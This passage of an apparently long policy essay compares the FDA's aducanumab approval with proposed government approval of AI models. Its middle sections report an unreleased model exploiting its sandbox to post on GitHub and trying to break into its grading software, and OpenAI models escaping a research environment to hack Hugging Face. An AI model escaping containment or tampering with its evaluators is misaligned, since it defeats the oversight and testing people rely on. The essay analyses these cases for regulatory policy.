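One study found the usual standard too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases it covered and too lax for the other five. Alexander summarized this as showing that the FDA is far too conservative overall, with a few small exceptions. A commenter pointed out that the study chose its diseases from the leading causes of premature death, so most were bound to be severe and the result could not be extended to milder conditions. Alexander accepted the correction. But the FDA generally wants two successful trials, so its real standard is stricter than the 2.5 percent in the study's model.

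The model's limit for Alzheimer's drugs is awkward for critics of the approval, because the averaged result of EMERGE and ENGAGE meets it. That result has a p-value of about 0.09, which counts differences in either direction. The model counts only differences in the drug's favor, which halves the figure to about 4.5 percent, just inside the 5.05 percent limit. But the model assumes that every drug has an even chance of working, and Alzheimer's drugs had failed for two decades. If the chance is one in ten, a rough calculation puts the limit below 1 percent, and the averaged result misses it by a wide margin. The model also leaves out the drug's price. So the study supports a lower bar for Alzheimer's drugs than for drugs for milder diseases, but it gives little support to this approval.

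### Was the approval a mistake?

The FDA's process was poor, but whether the drug helps patients is a separate question. Evidence on two later antibodies is relevant to that question.

The FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, also because it clears amyloid, and traditional approval later that year, after a trial confirmed a benefit. It gave donanemab traditional approval in 2024. On the 18-point scale that Biogen had used, patients on lecanemab declined 0.45 points less over eighteen months than those on placebo. For donanemab, the difference was 0.67 points among patients with low or medium tau. Both average differences are below the smallest change that matters, which Santos and da Silva (2026), in *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease*, put at about 1 point for people with mild impairment and 2 points for those with mild dementia.

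The newest systematic review, Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* (April 2026), is more negative. It covers 17 trials of seven antibodies, including aducanumab, with 20,342 participants. It concluded that the drugs probably make little or no difference to memory and thinking after eighteen months, and that removing amyloid does not seem to bring benefits patients would notice.

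The second conclusion drew heavy criticism. Tijms, van Harten and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical framing of Amyloid beta monoclonal antibody trials in Alzheimer's disease*, objected that averaging such different antibodies hides the effects of the better ones. Santos and da Silva point out that four of the seven antibodies removed no plaque or removed it incompletely, so the average cannot show what happens when a drug does clear it. The Cochrane reviewers replied in *Letter to the editor* that they had also analyzed each antibody separately, and that some of the older ones, including aducanumab, had removed amyloid. The critics are right about the average. But the approved drugs' own effects are also small, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a small effect is worth having.

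Aducanumab cleared about as much plaque as lecanemab. Researchers measure plaque on scans in centiloids, a scale on which a typical Alzheimer's patient scores about 100. Compared with placebo, high-dose aducanumab lowered the score by 64 in EMERGE and 54 in ENGAGE, and lecanemab lowered it by 59. Santos and da Silva cite an analysis of several antibodies' trials which estimates that each 10-centiloid reduction slows decline by about 0.06 points, assuming the drugs affect thinking only through amyloid. On that estimate, aducanumab should have slowed decline by roughly 0.39 points in EMERGE, as it did, and by 0.32 in ENGAGE, where high-dose patients did no better than those on placebo.

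The later evidence therefore makes EMERGE's positive result more believable than it was in 2021, but ENGAGE's negative result remains unexplained. Aducanumab may well have a benefit too small for most patients to notice, and it carries a substantial risk of brain swelling.

European regulators took a harder line on all three drugs. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing aducanumab in December 2021, and Biogen later withdrew the application. The agency also initially recommended against lecanemab and donanemab. Both won authorization after a second review, but only for patients with no more than one copy of ApoE4. Careful regulators therefore disagree even about the better drugs. Whether aducanumab was a false approval depends partly on how much benefit one thinks a drug should have to show, though that doesn't affect the criticism of how the FDA reached its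 decision.

### Three drugs out of 24

In a January 2025 study, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined whether other accelerated approvals had similar problems. The study covered 24 of the 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug center had granted since 1992 and found concerns in three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and hydroxyprogesterone caproate.

Eteplirsen treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. Its maker first tried to show it improved mobility. The FDA decided this would not work and pointed the company to a surrogate measure, the amount of a muscle protein called dystrophin. The agency's review team found the increase too small to predict a benefit, and outside advisers voted eight to six that the evidence was insufficient. The drug center's director overruled the team, arguing in part that the company would otherwise run out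 of money for research. A senior official formally disputed the approval, but the commissioner upheld it in 2016. Eight years later, the confirmatory trial had still not shown whether the drug works.

The FDA was much more careful with hydroxyprogesterone caproate, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. It rejected the drug at first and asked for more trials, and it took three rounds of review before every reviewer supported approval in 2011. The confirmatory trial still failed in 2019. A fairly careful process like this one will sometimes lead to a bad outcome when a regulator relies on a surrogate endpoint.

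Three problem cases among 24 drugs do not establish an error rate of 12.5 percent, because the inspector general's staff did not choose all 24 at random. They chose ten because people they interviewed had called the approvals concerning, and drew the other 14 at random from the remaining 268. All three problem cases were among the ten. The staff found no similar concerns among the 14, but even if 19 percent of the 268 approvals had such problems, a random draw of 14 would miss them all about one time in twenty. The true share of problem cases across all 278 approvals could therefore be anywhere from about 1 percent, if these three are the only cases, to nearly 20 percent. Even that range is rough, because only half of the 14 were cancer drugs, although most accelerated approvals are for cancer.

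The study also covered only the FDA's process, not whether its decisions were right, and it could miss unnoticed mistakes repeated in later approvals. After eteplirsen, the FDA approved three more Duchenne drugs based on similar effects on the same surrogate. One reviewer doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. All three drugs were in the study's sample, but the inspector general counted none as a concern.

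The sample also cannot show how often the FDA follows its outside advisers, because it contains only drugs the agency approved. According to the study's table, ten of the 24 drugs went to an advisory committee, and the committee supported seven. The other three were aducanumab, eteplirsen and mafenide acetate, an antibacterial from 1998, although the study's text implies that only aducanumab and eteplirsen lacked support. The FDA seldom overruled a committee to approve a drug in this group, but aducanumab was not the only case.

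### Why a famous failure is weak evidence

Suppose that a sound agency makes a bad decision in 1 percent of its accelerated approvals and a poor agency in 5 percent. These rates are invented for illustration. Over 278 approvals, the chance of at least one bad decision is:

- sound agency: 1 − 0.99²⁷⁸ ≈ 94%
- poor agency: 1 − 0.95²⁷⁸ ≈ 99.9999%

If every bad approval becomes a scandal, both agencies will almost certainly have at least one. Someone who thought the FDA was equally likely to be like either agency, and then learned that it had at least one scandal, should raise the probability that it is "poor" from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

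A randomly chosen approval is far more informative. If an investigator picked one this way and found that it was bad, that would favor a poor agency over a sound one by five to one, raising the probability that the agency is poor from 50 to 83 percent. A clean approval is weaker evidence in the other direction. If process problems are a fair stand-in for bad decisions, the inspector general's 14 clean approvals together favor a sound agency by about 1.8 to one.

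The number of scandals would also help tell the two agencies apart, since the sound one should produce about three and the poor one about 14. But a count is useful only if most mistakes come to light, and mistaken refusals rarely do. People who judge the FDA by its scandals will therefore see mostly its mistaken approvals, which is a version of Alexander's point about incentives.

A notorious case can still show how an agency goes wrong. Aducanumab and eteplirsen were each for a terrible disease with few or no good treatments, and patients pleaded for both drugs. In each case, the FDA relied on a surrogate endpoint when the evidence that patients were better off fell short, and senior officials sided against skeptical reviewers. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the FDA's mistakes are concentrated in applications like these, which a single error rate for the whole agency would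 hide.

### Repairs since 2022

A law signed on December 29, 2022 addressed the weakest part of accelerated approval, the follow-up after a drug is approved. The FDA may now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, and it can withdraw a drug by a faster procedure. The FDA took about four years after a failed trial to withdraw hydroxyprogesterone caproate, in April 2023, partly because the company demanded a hearing. For aducanumab, the power to require an earlier trial would have mattered more, since Biogen could have found it harder to abandon a trial that was already enrolling patients when sales began.

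The law also created a council of senior FDA officials to keep the use of accelerated approval consistent. It met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define when the council must advise on a particular drug, and suggested three triggers: reviewers disagree, outside advisers raise serious concerns, or the company relies on analyses outside its original plan. Aducanumab would have met all three. The inspector general also recommended keeping proper records of meetings with companies. The aducanumab file had records of only five meetings from the year of joint work, while congressional investigators had counted at least 40.

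The FDA accepted the recommendation on records but rejected mandatory council review. It argued that this would waste the time of officials from other parts of the agency and could disqualify them from deciding a later appeal if the FDA tried to withdraw the drug. It offered to have the leaders of the responsible center advise instead. That would have changed nothing for aducanumab, because the drug center's director favored approval. The council might not have stopped the approval either, because its members include leaders from the biologics and cancer centers, whose heads had both backed it. HHS OIG lists both recommendations as closed on May 18, 2026, the one on records as implemented and the one on the council as unimplemented.

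## What the case says about government approval of AI models

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the government was considering a new process for AI models that might create security risks. Companies would release these models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Taken literally, this is pre-release approval, which means a company may not release an AI model until a government body has cleared it.

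### Seven months of argument

Hassett was responding to Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic had given only a few partner companies access to it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. It had carried out 40 evaluations by then, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*.

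The White House soon retreated. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump rejected a draft order hours before he planned to sign it on May 21, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The order he signed on June 2 invites developers to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary security review before release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the review period fell from 90 days in the draft to 30. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

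Ten days later the government forced two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market anyway. The Commerce Department put export controls on them that barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States, and Anthropic found the rule so hard to enforce that it shut them down. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly call the program voluntary after what happened to Anthropic.

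Officials still rejected the label. The outgoing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told the *Financial Times* on July 3 that "there will not be an FDA for AI," according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. Krishnan objected that licensing would put "sand in the gears" of innovation and weaken the country against China, ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported.

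Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, took the other side on a podcast on October 6. ifeng's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) reports his view that AI companies should have to convince a regulator before release, as drug companies must convince the FDA. Hinton said that convincing the FDA costs a drug company about a billion dollars, a cost Scott Alexander's essay had objected to, and he thought AI should face at least that kind of requirement.

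By December the government had accepted a measure much weaker than Hinton's proposal. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have now agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord has no penalties for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. For now federal approval is formally optional, though the government has shown that it can take a model off the market.

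### Objections and earlier proposals

Two days after Hassett's remark, Lyons (2026) argued against government approval in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lyons argued that researchers can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model's behavior depends on an almost unlimited range of inputs and uses. Even its developers can't predict all its failures, so a certificate would give "a false sense of security." The cost of getting one would also protect large companies from startups. Lyons would rely instead on companies' own caution, which had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos, and on lawsuits when models cause harm.

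Aducanumab shows that drugs can be hard to evaluate too, which weakens the contrast between them and AI models. Its chemistry was fixed and Biogen ran two large trials, yet experts still disagree about whether it works. But this does little to support government approval of AI models, because if randomized trials left so much doubt about one antibody, evaluators without comparable trials will probably be left with more.

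The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval too, because it expects industry influence and political favoritism. But Cato's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the informal system is in some ways worse. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, and a system created by Congress would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic had to negotiate privately, and nobody outside knew what had made its models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

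People were already making many of these arguments in 2024. Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, doubted that politicians could see a way forward when the best technologists were struggling to. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed a detailed approval system, modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Developers would need permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. The regulator would then list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) took no position on whether to create a new agency. It found that FDA methods suit finished applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might cause.

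The articles by Lyons, Londoño and the Center for American Progress do not mention aducanumab, nor does the AI Now Institute's chapter on lessons from the FDA. Alexander's essay does not discuss AI. Any lesson for AI from the drug's approval is therefore an inference, and at least four seem worth testing.

### Who decides, and who writes the questions

The FDA had plenty of expertise, but the statisticians and outside advisers who doubted aducanumab could not stop its approval because other officials chose the questions and made the decision. If AI approval works the same way, hiring better evaluators will help less than setting clear rules for who can overrule them and who decides what they test.

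The June order is weak on both points. The National Security Agency runs the order's benchmarks, which are classified, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that the order does not define the standard for deciding which models it covers, and that developers can do little to challenge a decision. A classified process could keep a dispute like the one over aducanumab hidden for years. Outsiders know about that dispute because the FDA held a public meeting and released its reviews, and Congress later published internal minutes.

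Experts were on both sides of the aducanumab decision, with the FDA's neuroscience office and clinical pharmacologists favoring the drug. Someone has to decide when experts disagree, and letting any skeptical reviewer block a product would lead regulators to reject many that should be approved. AI evaluation also has a staff shortage that drug review did not. According to the America First Policy Institute, CAISI has about 30 staff and has received $30 million since 2024, less than its counterparts in Canada and Singapore. An AI regulator probably needs both more experts and a rule that anyone who overrules them must publish the dissent and answer it.

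### Test scores as surrogates

A safety test is much like a surrogate endpoint. The public wants to know whether a model will do serious harm once millions of people can use it. Evaluators can't observe that before release, so they measure something else, such as whether the model can complete a simulated cyberattack. The AI Now Institute warns that a system can work well under controlled conditions but fail in the real world.

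*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI found in 2026 that models working on long tasks posed risks its existing evaluations had missed. One unreleased model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which was to post it on GitHub. The model had no access to the wider internet, so it spent an hour exploiting flaws in its sandbox until it could post there. In another case, it tried to break into the software that was grading it to look at other models' answers. Amyloid was an uncertain guide to patients' health, but the FDA did not have to worry that the drug would tamper with the scans.

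The FDA turned to amyloid reduction as a basis for approving aducanumab only after the clinical evidence had fallen short. A regulator under pressure to approve a popular AI model could also switch to a different measure after seeing poor results. For example, if the model failed a test of what it could do with its safeguards off, the regulator could approve it because it refused a high share of dangerous requests.

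Regulators of AI models have to rely on surrogate measures, because the alternative is to wait for the harm. Changing those measures can be reasonable. OpenAI, for example, responded sensibly to what it had learned when it paused its model and designed new safeguards that follow an agent's behavior over a whole task. A change deserves more trust when it reveals a failure the old test missed than when it allows approval of a product that failed the old test. A regulator could require outside review of changes that help the applicant, which the FDA did not do for aducanumab.

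It would also help to know whether AI models with better scores cause fewer serious incidents after release. Without that evidence, a pass mark is largely a guess. The FDA could at least point to trials of other antibodies as evidence that reducing amyloid predicts clinical benefit.

### Working closely with the companies

Regulators learn a lot from the companies they regulate and may come to depend on them. The FDA's joint work with Biogen carried that risk. AI evaluators will need at least as much contact with developers, who control access to unreleased models and know the most about how they behave. A center with 30 staff can't reproduce that knowledge.

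Funding can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that leading AI companies fund a body to test their models, at first voluntarily and at least 30 days before release. The proposed body would be modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. Kahn reports that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted," it labeled none, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 qualified. The FDA itself relies partly on industry fees, and the AI Now Institute argues that having to account for its budget to the companies paying those fees weakens the agency.

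Keeping industry at a distance can also deprive the government of expertise. The Trump administration replaced its original choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. This removed a possible conflict of interest, but CAISI also lost someone who knew a leading developer from the inside. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

The better lesson from aducanumab is that one team should help a developer design the tests and a separate team should decide whether the results are good enough. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer draw up the certification plan together, which makes this separation more important. However, staffing two teams would be hard for an office as small as CAISI.

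### A second check

Medicare's refusal to pay for general use limited the damage from the FDA's decision. The AI Now Institute calls doctors and insurers a "second line of defense" in medicine and finds that AI has little comparable protection.

Medicare was effective for reasons that are hard to copy. It had to answer a different legal question from the FDA's, it had taken no part in the FDA's review, and most of Biogen's target patients depended on it. The auditors in the September accord are not in that position, because the companies hire them. Courts are independent but usually act after the harm. Cloud providers could refuse to run a dangerous model, but the largest ones, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, also develop AI. Insurers and large customers, including government agencies, look more promising if they do their own testing. But no single buyer is likely to have Medicare's influence.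 Buyers also mostly protect themselves, and the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not be buyers.

A second check can also be wrong, as Medicare's was when it restricted better antibodies along with aducanumab. The Center for American Progress wants courts, and possibly Congress, to be able to reverse government restrictions on AI models. That would guard against mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals, so a complete system would also need a check on approvals.

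### Where the comparison breaks down

The dispute over aducanumab was mainly about whether the drug helped patients, while Hassett and Hinton were talking about safety. The case is therefore better evidence of how regulators handle ambiguous data under pressure than of how well they spot a dangerous product.

The harm from a bad drug also falls mostly on the people who take it, and it stops spreading when sales stop. Biogen could set a last date for treatment. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable in June before bringing it back with tighter safeguards. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall every copy. Even a quick withdrawal can't undo a cyberattack the model has already helped carry out.

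Some of the harm from AI models happens before release, so requiring approval for sale can't prevent it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. The episode is evidence against Lyons's confidence in companies' own caution, and equally against a system that begins at release. *Certified Safe* proposes starting supervision before training for this sort of reason, and it lists unauthorized use inside the company among the main difficulties.

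AI also lacks settled trial methods. Drug reviewers can usually check whether a product beats a placebo on an agreed measure. No such measure exists for general-purpose models, and their developers seldom make claims specific enough to test. Each aducanumab trial treated patients for 18 months, while the June order allows 30 days for the whole review.

### What the errors cost

Alexander concluded that the FDA should be as lenient as possible. Whether that carries over to AI depends largely on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Suppose that 5 percent of the models that developers submit are unsafe. A lax gate passes 20 percent of the unsafe models and refuses 5 percent of the safe ones. A strict gate passes only 5 percent of the unsafe models but refuses 30 percent of the safe ones. All these numbers are invented. For each model submitted, the expected errors are:

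| | False approvals | False refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| Lax gate | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0100 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0.0575 |
| Strict gate | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.2850 | 0.2875 |

If both kinds of error cost the same, the lax gate is five times better than the strict one, and having no gate is slightly better still. Now let a false approval cost *k* times as much as a false refusal. The strict gate beats the lax one when the false approvals it prevents are worth more than the extra refusals:

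*k* × (0.0100 − 0.0025) > 0.2850 − 0.0475, so *k* > about 32

The lax gate is better than no gate once *k* exceeds about 1.2. The threshold of 32 rises to 165 if only 1 percent of models are unsafe and falls to about 7 if 20 percent are.

For drugs, *k* is often small. Montazerhodjat and Lo's figures for Alzheimer's drugs imply that a false approval does about 0.4 times as much harm as a false refusal (0.07 ÷ 0.18), which makes Alexander's preference for leniency easy to understand. But *k* could be in the hundreds or thousands for an AI model that lets criminals attack hospitals and power grids, especially if nobody can recall the model. Someone can therefore consistently agree with Alexander about drugs and still want strict approval requirements for AI.

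His conclusion might still hold for many models. Most are probably not dangerous enough to raise *k* above 32, and refusing a useful one can also leave people less safe. Hugging Face said in July that it had used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models interfered with its defense. Britain began studying how losing access to American models would affect its economy and security, partly because of the restrictions on Fable. Sacks warned that a "DMV for AI," named after the offices that license American drivers, would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Refusing a model is also less useful if a foreign developer soon releases one with the same abilities, because the refusal then delays the danger only briefly.

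When *k* is above about 270, refusing every model is better than using the strict gate, because even a 5 percent chance of passing an unsafe model is too high. The useful step then is to improve the test. A gate that caught as many unsafe models as the strict one and refused as few safe ones as the lax one would be better than both at any value of *k*. Alexander makes the same point about judgment and thresholds.

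A second check could bring some of that improvement. Two lax gates in a row would pass 4 percent of unsafe models (0.20 × 0.20) and reject about 10 percent of safe ones, and both error rates are lower than the single strict gate's. But this works only if the gates make their mistakes independently, and two bodies using the same benchmark would not. If unsafe models have learned to pass that benchmark, raising the pass mark may reject more safe models while stopping hardly any more unsafe ones.
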